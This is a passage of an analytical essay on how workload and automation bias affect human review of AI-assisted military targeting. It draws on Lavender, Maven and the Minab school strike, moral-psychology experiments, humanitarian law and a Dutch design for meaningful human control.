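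At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each it takes 1,850 hours, which six people working eight-hour shifts could finish in only about six weeks. A careful investigation of a person's life would take far longer than three minutes. If the reported error rate of 10% held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. That rate is uncertain because it comes from an internal assessment that nobody outside has audited, and the 20-second figure is one officer's habit, which may not be the average.

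The military describes what analysts are required to do and the officers describe what they did, so the two accounts of review conflict less than they appear to. An officer who said he had "zero added value as a human" may have been following the rules that the military published. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many targets they rejected, would do much to show how review worked in practice.

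RUSI reports that Israel now "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. Those databases may or may not include Gospel and Lavender. Banking should help with overload, since analysts can review each target in peacetime without others waiting. But the review can be wrong if the target's entry is out of date.

### Thirty recommendations an hour

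If the software sends an analyst 30 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, her utilisation is 1.5. That is the same as the swarm commander's with 30 possible targets, but new recommendations keep arriving. She can check 20 an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 recommendations are waiting, and some of the targets will have moved.

The table compares four remedies, each of which brings the analyst's utilisation down to 0.75. The comparison is based on the assumptions that three of the 30 recommendations are wrong, that a three-minute check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and that a 90-second check catches half.

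| Remedy | What changes | Wrong approvals per hour | What else it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Two analysts check 15 each | 0.6 | Twice the staff, who may apply different standards |
| Fewer recommendations | The software sends only 15 | 0.3 | Thirteen or fourteen real targets an hour that nobody sees |
| Less checking | Each check takes 90 seconds | 1.5 | The analyst has no time to look for evidence that is not on the screen |
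| Automatic approval | The software approves 15 and the analyst checks the rest | 1.8 | Nobody has judged half of the attacks |

The percentages are invented, but most reasonable changes to them would not alter the order. Better software could improve the second and fourth rows if it could identify doubtful recommendations and either withhold them or send them to the analyst. It could not do this for a mistake that nothing in its data indicated, such as an old record that lists a school as a barracks.

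Three of the remedies require someone in authority to hire an analyst, change a setting or write a rule, but an analyst can check less without anyone's permission. If no one chooses another remedy, an analyst with a growing queue and a commander waiting will probably look at each target for less time. Even if she keeps up, a 90-second look may not satisfy the legal duty to take precautions.

### More targets can cancel the saving

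Now suppose an upgrade gathers everything the analyst needs on one page, so that she can do the same check in 90 seconds and catch just as many errors. Her utilisation falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Her commander sees that she has time to spare and asks for 60 recommendations an hour, which brings her utilisation back to 1.5.

Load is the number of targets multiplied by the time each one takes, so it falls only if the time per target shrinks by a larger factor than the number of targets grows. There is strong pressure to increase that number. Britain wants a tenfold increase in lethality within ten years, and RUSI mentions a European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. At three minutes each, checking them would take 150 hours a day. If analysts were kept busy for only three-quarters of an eight-hour shift, he would need 25 of them for this job alone.

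General Walker's figures do not show whether cognitive load rose or fell. They describe a cycle that takes one hour instead of 72, but some of the 72 hours may have been spent waiting for messages or for the next meeting. If the software removed only that waiting, officers lost no time to think, but they did if it also cut the hours they spent arguing about the plan. To find out, an evaluator would have to record how long staff spent on each kind of work before and after the software was introduced.

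### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

The arithmetic assumes that a person who has time to check will find errors. Experiments suggest that whether she does depends on what she knows about AI, how reliable the software usually is, and whether she can look again.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most experienced. Responses also depended on how hard the task was and whether people had been told that the adviser was highly competent or well tested. The finding about experience is awkward for an army that plans a short familiarisation course, since operators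 with a little knowledge may be the most prone to the bias. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared software that only organised information with software that recommended a decision. When the software was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. When it was right only 60% of the time, the type of help made no such difference, perhaps because people stay on guard against software that is often wrong. If so, targeting software that has been right for weeks would be harder to doubt, much as Patriot's crews found.

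A newer study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), used a task closer to a decision to kill. People saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it and decide whether to strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

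Holbrook's volunteers could not look at the pictures again, so they had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's assessment. An analyst can usually look again if the queue leaves time, but at 20 seconds a target her position is much closer to theirs. None of these experiments tested trained analysts working through dozens of recommendations an hour for a whole shift, so we can't take an error rate for a real targeting cell from them.

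### The case that Maven gives people more time to think

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, makes the strongest argument that AI tools save time on handling data rather than on judgement. Before these tools, he said in March 2026, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer similarly described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

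Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, 97 for collecting data and three for analysis, and Maven cuts the collection to seven minutes. In the same 100 minutes, the analyst's commander could now have her spend 93 minutes analysing that one target, 31 times as long as before, or process ten targets with three minutes of analysis each.

There is some evidence for the benefit. A battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division told DefenseScoop that tools it had built in Maven had reduced "monotonous staff work", though these tools handled personnel and equipment records. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it supports this mostly by describing how quickly users can validate labels and move between data sources. This shows that staff have an opportunity to think for longer, but not that they have used it.

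The published results look more like the second choice. They include a tenfold increase in targets per day, which fits an armed force spending the saved time on more targets. If the officer's account is right, the 20-second checks of Lavender's targets are an extreme case.

The data on civilian deaths is so far hard to interpret. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) reports 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The US also loosened its targeting rules and moved approval to lower-ranking officers in the same period, and nobody can separate the effects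 of those changes from the software's.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. The account below comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

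The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, quoting Bloomberg, says that staff matched sites to the plan in days rather than the weeks or months it had once taken, with more than a thousand potential targets to reassess and approve.

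Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The staff's expectation is still a form of automation bias. Displaying confidence scores would not have corrected it, because the staff were trusting the system to do a check that it did not do.

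More time might have saved the school. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, so an analyst who opened a recent image could have seen the problem in a few minutes. But time had not been enough before the war. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that did not connect to the targeting database. People reviewed the building several more times in the following years, without the pressure of a war or a thousand-target list, and nobody corrected the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). As in Uruzgan, somebody saw the warning sign, but the people who made the decision were not told.

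The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian harm team, whose job was to look for such mistakes, from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts, but it would at least have been a check by someone whose job was not to find targets quickly.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. Central Command has tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that human oversight in its present form cannot keep up with machine-speed targeting, so governments should agree which judgements stay with people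 and use AI to improve the checks.

Comparing a thousand database entries with recent images is a good use of the software, because tired people skip this kind of work. The comparison also creates new work for staff. If the new function flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took an hour to resolve, a one-person civilian harm team would need more than twelve working days to get through them.

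## What load and time pressure do to moral judgement

An analyst who gives each target 20 seconds will miss things she would have found in three minutes. It is less clear whether being busy also makes her worse at judging what she does notice. Her decisions about targets are moral decisions, meaning they affect human values such as life, safety or privacy. Since the 2000s psychologists have studied how distraction, hurry and tiredness affect such decisions, mostly by asking people about hypothetical dilemmas involving runaway trains. Far fewer experiments have used military tasks.

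### Two ways of deciding about a runaway train

In the usual story, a train is about to kill five workmen. You can pull a lever to send it down a siding, where it will kill one man instead. In another version, the only way to stop the train is to push a very large man off a footbridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people are more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

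Researchers call accepting one death to save five a utilitarian answer, after the theory that actions should be judged by their consequences. They call refusing a deontological answer, after theories that rule out some actions whatever good they would do. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that the two answers come from different mental processes. On his dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, while counting the lives saved takes slower, deliberate reasoning. On this theory, people who approve of the push have made an effort to override their first reaction.

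Greene and his colleagues first supported the theory with brain scans, but scans show only which areas are active during a judgement. Interfering with a process gives better evidence about causes, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. If utilitarian answers need deliberate reasoning, a second task that uses the same mental capacity should make them slower or rarer without affecting the emotional ones.

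*Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2008) tested how cognitive load affects moral judgement in 82 people. Each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time, with a stream of digits running beneath it. Under load, people also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. The share of utilitarian answers did not change, so *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) counts the result as only partial support for the theory.

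A delay could still matter to an operator with a deadline. Suppose she needs 40 seconds to weigh up a strike, a second task adds 15, and the target will be out of reach in 50. The second task would force her to either decide before she has finished thinking or let the target go.

### Later studies disagree

Other researchers did find fewer utilitarian answers under cognitive load. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged the dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots or a string of digits.

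The size of the effect seems to depend on the dilemma. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that remembering more dots made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but made no difference when the sacrifice would save 500. Quinlan and Cohen report a rival reading of the same data, that load may have made people more responsive to consequences, since the number of lives at stake affected their answers only under load. In another experiment, a heavier load cut utilitarian answers from 84% to 63% in a dilemma about a plane and from 93% to 68% in one about a cave, but they stayed at 86% in the trolley dilemma.

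The larger studies found little effect from time pressure or cognitive load. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) hurried 543 people and made another 559 wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas and the delayed group to 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. In a separate test with 311 people, cognitive load had no significant effect either.

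Attempts to replicate earlier experiments have also failed to support the theory. In 2018 a replication project repeated Greene's digit task with 85 people and did not find the slowing. Another well-known study had reported that people gave more utilitarian answers after solving puzzles designed to make them reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* records two failed attempts to replicate this result.

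The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis that combined 68 studies of about 14,000 people, in which researchers had either encouraged reflection or made it harder. People with more opportunity to reflect gave slightly more utilitarian answers, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with more opportunity to reflect would give the more utilitarian answer about 52% of the time. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared after a correction for small studies that probably went unpublished because they contradicted the theory.

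The assumption that people reach utilitarian answers only after deliberating also looks doubtful. In one experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then another after thinking it over. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of cases, and people switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in only 11%. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017) presents evidence that people who refuse the sacrifice still intuitively sense the case for it. A hurried operator may therefore be able to grasp both sides of a simple choice.

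### Sleep loss and stress

Tiredness and stress are closer to military conditions than counting fives is, but the evidence on them is thinner. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites two studies, one with only 26 participants, in which sleep-deprived people took longer to reach utilitarian judgements.

The meta-analysis included ten studies in which researchers kept people awake or put them under stress before they judged the dilemmas. The average effect on people's answers was larger than that of cognitive load, but still not clearly different from zero. Six of the ten studies tested students and two tested people online. The stressors included a hard session on an exercise bike and an unpleasant social test. These can raise heart rate or stress hormones, but they don't put anyone in danger or make them responsible for other people's lives.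 The studies can't show how an officer would judge after several nights of broken sleep on operations.

### Why a changed answer need not be a worse one

Even a large change in people's answers would be hard to interpret, because philosophers don't agree on the right answer to the footbridge dilemma. A distracted person who stops approving of the push may have lost track of the lives it would save, or she may have stopped talking herself out of a sound objection to killing.

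According to *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, a utilitarian answer could come from stronger control over emotion or from weaker emotion in the first place. Six patients with damage to an area at the front of the brain were more willing than other people to approve of sacrifices like the push. Greene attributed this to the damage weakening their emotional response. An exhausted analyst who becomes more willing to accept civilian deaths might likewise care less, without having reasoned any better.

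Quinlan and Cohen go further and doubt that an answer reveals how someone reasoned. To infer the reasoning from the answer, a researcher must assume that people reason in only these two ways, that each way always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants pull the lever, that half may be utilitarians, or everyone may be guessing. The dilemmas are also questionable. Five professional philosophers examined a set adapted from Greene's and judged that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

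Quinlan and Cohen prefer a theory in which people compare how much they value each option and take longer when the values are close. Cohen helped develop that theory, so independent tests of it would be useful. But their objection to inferring how people reason from their answers holds even if the theory is wrong.

### Cadets, cameras and AI labels

Military experiments can avoid some of these problems because rules of engagement make certain decisions wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) used such rules to score the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets. The study, published by the Australian Army, tested whether labels from "vision AI", software that detects and names objects in video, would change when people shoot.

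Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. Cadets learned in the briefing that the area was hostile but that civilians there also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and the cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip run.

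The researchers made 24 clips in two series, and each cadet saw 12. In the first series the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and held a rifle or a camera. In the second the stranger was a man or a woman and held a gun or a phone. Each combination came in three versions, with correct labels, wrong labels or none. The researchers added the labels to the video themselves, imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial system. This is a discrete-choice experiment, in which researchers vary several features at once and use statistics to work out how much each affects the choice.

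Fifty-four cadets watched clear video, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help. They darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets. The labels still made no significant difference, but the object in the stranger's hands did. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often cadets would decide correctly with a wrong label on the screen and the other features held constant.

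| Object in the stranger's hands | Correct decision | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

On these estimates, cadets would shoot a person holding a camera about two times in three when the video was clear, and four times in five when it was blurred. The researchers chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers also meet unfamiliar objects in real operations.

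Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They write that, with clear video, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Those figures don't fit the researchers' own estimates for the rifle and the camera. They would fit if 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone who posed no threat, so the cadets were too ready to shoot.

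### Why the labels made so little difference

Cadets stayed confident in their decisions even when those decisions were wrong, and were more confident with blurred video than with clear video. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that the briefing had warned cadets the labels might be wrong. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than on an unfamiliar tool.

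The cadets still felt some influence from the labels. When the video was blurred, they said in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels that the label had made their decision worse, compared with 34.2% when the video was clear. But in 22.1% of responses, they said that a wrong label had helped, probably because it agreed with a mistake they had already made.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a real effect in the blurred clips. For a stranger with a rifle, an estimated 87% of decisions were correct with a wrong label and 70% with none. This large gap was not statistically significant with only 27 cadets, so the results don't establish that labels don't matter when people can't see well.

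The cadets were also under little load. They watched one stranger at a time, and some complained that the clips were too slow. Holbrook's volunteers, who saw images only briefly and could not look again, usually gave in when a robot disagreed with them. The two experiments suggest that people rely on a machine more when they have less chance to look for themselves. But the tasks and the people also differed, so testing this would require varying the viewing time within one experiment.

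It is also unclear how far the Australian study measured moral judgement, because its scores don't separate two possible reasons for shooting a photographer. The cadet may have mistaken the camera for a weapon, which is an error of perception, or may have been unsure and fired anyway, which suggests too little care about killing an innocent person.

### A simulator that follows the pilot's eyes

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, are developing a combat flight simulator that could help tell these mistakes apart. They want to study how pilots and automation should divide the work when a decision may involve lethal force, so that automation supports pilots without overloading them or causing automation bias or a loss of situation awareness. The simulated missions change as they go on, and pilots have more than two options.

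The researchers plan to track pilots' eyes and record other behaviour while they decide. Suppose a pilot approves a strike although a bus is parked beside the target. If he never looked at the bus, he may have been too busy to find it. If he looked at it for several seconds, he probably saw it and misjudged what it was or gave it too little weight. Eye tracking can't show which, so the researchers would also need to ask him. Their published summary describes the simulator and the measurements but gives no results.

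### From the screen to combat

In combat, load probably does most harm before the moral choice, when operators are still working out the facts. The trolley experiments leave out this stage, because participants already know exactly who will die and who will live. An analyst has to find out whether the men in a vehicle are fighters and whether there are children behind them, and an overloaded analyst with good values may still get this wrong. Pilots flying two simulated drones missed more bunkers than pilots flying one, which is much firmer evidence than anything showing that load changes people's values.

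People may also act differently when the consequences are real. Quinlan and Cohen describe an experiment in which participants saw six live mice and an electric shock machine. Five mice would get a painful but harmless shock after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the sixth. When the mice were there, 16% of people did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who only read about the choice. This difference appeared even though shocking a mouse is far less serious than killing a person. Answers to surveys about imaginary dilemmas did not predict what people did with the mice.

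Training and rules are another difference. A soldier with a rule against firing at a certain kind of site doesn't have to work out the ethics from scratch. In three experiments that allowed people to follow an outside rule, those under load were more likely to give utilitarian or rule-based answers. Clear rules might therefore protect judgement when people are busy, if they fit the case.

The Australian clips are closer to combat than the trolley stories, but only 10 of the 81 cadets had operated a remote weapon and only 4 had been in combat. Each cadet's session took about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire, while real operations can last for hours. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend longer experiments with higher stakes, less time to decide, several people moving at once and cases where the right decision is less obvious.

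### The experiment nobody has done

None of these studies combined trained operators, a measured workload and decisions scored against a moral standard. An experiment could combine all three by having targeting analysts work full shifts in a simulator. Each analyst would work one shift with 10 recommendations an hour and another with 30, in random order. The researchers would use questionnaires and a secondary task to check that the shift with 30 was more demanding.

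Before the experiment, a panel of lawyers, ethicists and experienced operators would decide which responses to each case were acceptable. Some cases should have a clear answer, such as a school that the database lists as a barracks. In others, the right response would be to wait or ask for another picture. The analyst would need these options because a choice between shooting and holding fire would not show whether she recognises that she knows too little. Where the panel disagreed, the researchers could record the analyst's reasons without marking her answer wrong.

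The researchers would then score separately whether she noticed the important evidence, whether she looked for more, and what she decided. If high load made her more likely to approve a strike after she had noticed children in the picture, that would be evidence that load had affected her moral judgement.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because serious mistakes should be rare. Suppose analysts wrongly approve 5% of the unlawful targets under low load and 10% under high load. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 430 decisions on unlawful targets at each level. If one recommended target in ten were unlawful, they would need about 4,300 recommendations at each level. At 10 an hour, the low-load shifts alone would take about 430 hours, or nearly eight hours each for 55 analysts. The researchers would need more decisions if some analysts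 were consistently more careful than others.

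## Why overload is an ethical and legal problem

Armed forces can ask who is responsible for overload without first knowing whether it changes people's values. An analyst who cares about the children in a school may still approve an attack on it because she had too little time to identify the building, and somebody else usually decided how much time she had.

### From workload to responsibility

The argument that overload is an ethical problem, as well as a practical one, has four steps:

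1. Law and ethics require a person to make certain judgements about the use of force.
2. Those judgements take attention and time.
3. A commander or designer who foresees that this person will have too much to do, and goes ahead anyway, takes away the attention and time she needs.
4. The commander or designer therefore shares responsibility for the mistakes that follow.

An armed force that promises that an analyst will check every target is relying on her judgement, so it has to make that judgement possible. This argument doesn't need a rule that only people may ever decide. Someone who thinks that only results matter may reject such a rule if software made fewer mistakes than people, but the force would still be relying on the analyst's judgement for as long as it promised her checks.

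The evidence that busy people miss facts is stronger than the evidence from the trolley experiments that they choose differently when they already know all the facts. An operator needs the facts to judge an attack, and to refuse one. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers have not been able to excuse a crime simply by saying that they obeyed orders, so they have to be able to recognise an unlawful order. A software recommendation is not an order, but an analyst who approves it at a glance is unlikely to notice if something is wrong.

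Working in a hurry may also harm judgement in the longer term. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, draw on Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom through practice. Staff who repeatedly defer to AI under time pressure practise deferring instead of judging. The two US Army instructors argue that this could weaken officers' judgement even if the AI's advice is more accurate than their own. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure anyone's judgement. If they are right, an analyst who has spent a year doing 20-second checks might not use the time well even when given three minutes.

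Commanders can often foresee overload with simple arithmetic. If a commander knows that an analyst needs three minutes for each target but orders her to clear 30 an hour, he is in effect ordering two-minute checks. A designer who tested the software at ten recommendations an hour is harder to blame if the commander later tripled the rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, puts more weight on design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. That is true of what the software can show or explain, but a commander can still change the number of targets or analysts.

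Foreseeable overload does not explain every mistake. The drone crew in the Uruzgan strike, for example, noticed the reports of children and played them down.

An analyst who knows that she can't check a target properly can refuse to approve it or tell her commander that she is falling behind. If she approves it and says nothing, she shares the blame with her commander. She is less to blame if refusing would have ended her career, or if the software had been right for so long that she no longer realised how little she was checking.

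### What the law asks of the person deciding

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain is a party to it. The United States is not, but it accepts the basic rules of distinction and proportionality as binding.

| Duty | What it requires | What an overloaded operator may fail to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Aim attacks only at fighters and military targets | Notice that the men in a vehicle are travellers |
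| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Find out who else is in the building |
| Feasible precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Open a recent picture, or ask whether the attack could wait |
| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians throughout military operations | Keep track of changes near a target she approved that morning |

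Proportionality depends most on deliberation, because it has no formula. Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a block of flats. An officer has to estimate how many people are at home, how much damage the launcher could do, and whether it will soon move somewhere emptier. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and appeals to common sense and good faith. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. This standard protects an officer who considered these questions and got the answer wrong, but gives less protection to one who approved the attack without time to consider them, since a reasonable commander might have waited.

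### Does "feasible" excuse overload or forbid it?

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

An overloaded operator can use this definition in her defence. If she had 20 seconds for each target, she could not have opened another database, so she did everything that was feasible. But the duty to take precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include the commander who set the pace. He may have had weeks to add a second analyst or shorten the list, which would have made it feasible to give her three minutes for each target.

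Both claims can be true, because the operator may have acted reasonably in a situation that the commander should not have created. The Protocol doesn't limit how much work one person may be given, so lawyers have to infer the commander's duty from the general rules. The duty of constant care is the most promising basis, because it applies throughout an operation and not only at the moment of attack. It is a weaker basis for blaming a designer who finished the software years before the war.

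The commander can answer that military considerations count too. If rockets are landing on a town and the launcher will move in two minutes, the enemy has set the deadline and waiting could cost lives. But when an armed force plans to attack a list of buildings on the first day of a war, it chooses both the date and the length of the list, and most of the buildings will still be there a week later. Attacking everything at once may bring a real advantage, but the commander has to weigh it against the checks he is giving up. Overload that an armed force creates is therefore harder to excuse than overload caused by an enemy.

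NSCAI, the US national commission on AI and security, did not draw this distinction when it wrote that the human involvement needed for accountability varies with the "time criticality of the situation". That makes sense for incoming rockets, but if it applied to every fast operation, a commander could reduce the human involvement required by speeding up the operation.

The operator's excuse may also protect her commander. Criminal law can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but an operator who makes an honest mistake has usually not committed a crime. Under the Protocol, a disproportionate attack is a grave breach only if the person launches it wilfully, knowing that the harm will be excessive. A state could therefore break the law of armed conflict without any individual committing a crime, so it matters whether the commander has his own duty to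 keep the workload manageable.

### Blame without control

Operators sometimes take too much of the blame when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person nearest the system may take the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown came close to this position, because the Army's board recommended a reprimand for him despite the badly designed standby procedure.

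Investigators can test whether an operator had real control by giving other trained operators the same screen, workload and time. If most of them make the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the job. The participants should not know that the case involves a mistake, because knowing would make it much easier to find.

An operator may also blame herself. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes moral injury as damage to the conscience of someone who commits, witnesses or fails to prevent an act that violates their moral beliefs. It can cause guilt, shame and a loss of trust in other people. Researchers usually distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which has more to do with fear.

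Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer soldiers would have to kill. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks operators may instead feel that they and the machine acted together. He compares them to a company commander who feels responsible for what his Marines do, even though he can't control each of them. His argument is theoretical and concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

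An overloaded analyst has a more direct reason to feel responsible, because she gave the approval. She might learn a week later that a family died in a building she had looked at for 20 seconds. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, defined moral injury as a betrayal of "what's right" by someone in legitimate authority. His definition would fit an analyst who had warned her commander that she couldn't keep up. Researchers would have to follow analysts for years and record both their workload and their symptoms to find out how often this happens.

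### A Dutch design for keeping moral decisions with people

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, is one attempt to prevent these problems through design. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values. This includes decisions whose effects come later in the chain of command, and decisions to do nothing or to delegate. A commander who decides how many targets an analyst must judge is therefore also making a moral decision.

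Van Diggelen and colleagues' rule is that only people make moral decisions. A machine may still carry out a decision that a person has made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew chose. It is less clear whether a person or the machine has made the decision if a naval mine explodes because it recognises a type of ship by its sound, or if an uncrewed vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They accept that there is no sharp boundary and would leave experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

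A person must also have enough time, information and situation awareness to make the decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that without these, the task is impossible. They compare the person's situation to that of a driver whose self-driving car unexpectedly hands over control in difficult traffic.

Taken literally, the rule could itself cause overload. A drone's height affects the privacy of the people below, so a person would have to decide its height whenever it came near a house. To avoid this, van Diggelen and colleagues divide control into prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, and realtime control, which they exercise when it does. Prior control gives people less information about the situation but more time to think than realtime control, which may leave them too little. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving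 last-minute adjustments for realtime control.

Suppose a drone comes across civilians 12 times an hour and each decision takes two minutes. Deciding every case as it arises would take the operator 24 minutes an hour, a utilisation of 0.4 before she does anything else. If a rule agreed at the briefing covers ten of the cases, she needs only four minutes. The saving is worthwhile only if the rule is right. If the rule keeps the drone high above all civilians, the operator may not see that some are injured.

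The proposal describes several "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. The table shows how some of them apply to the drone.

| Arrangement | What happens | Effect on the operator's load | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person takes over | The operator watches the drone and takes control when she sees civilians | Low, then suddenly high | She has to stay alert and notice in time |
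| The machine asks | The drone detects civilians and asks her what to do | Lower, because she need not watch constantly | She gets no warning about anyone the software misses |
| The person decides beforehand | She forbids low flight over civilians before take-off | Moves to the planning stage | The rule may not fit what happens |
| The person decides twice | She sets a rule beforehand and makes the final decision when the case arises | Some at both stages | Confirming may become a habit |

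The first arrangement depends on the kind of monitoring that people do badly. It also requires the operator to be available and to know enough about the situation to take over. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves call acting as a failsafe dull and time-consuming, and say the patterns cannot guarantee meaningful control.

They suggest that control up to the last moment might protect drone pilots from the distress of killing people at long range. It could also increase that distress, since a pilot who confirms each attack may feel more responsible for it.

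The proposal also limits where machines may act by themselves. The Goalkeeper gun, which defends ships against missiles, fires automatically only in open water, where targets are clear and falling debris is less dangerous. An armed ground robot might likewise operate on an open battlefield but not in a town. Such limits can reduce load as well as risk, because they keep the machine away from places where an operator would face many difficult decisions.

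To test some of these ideas, van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to walk through a simulated mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. In the mission, teams of soldiers and unarmed robot dogs had to search for victims and possible attackers after an explosion in a block of flats. Several participants said that meaningful control was important but should not increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they couldn't see what the robot was doing. At a workshop a week later, one participant argued that care should always come before speed.

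The soldiers' comments led to a new requirement to limit communication with the robots, and van Diggelen and colleagues suggested prior control as one way to meet it. The exercise did not show that prior control works, because the team had not yet chosen any of the patterns. The report gives no workload scores, and nobody in the exercise had to decide whether to fire. But the soldiers' comments suggest that operators may not welcome a safeguard that adds to their work.

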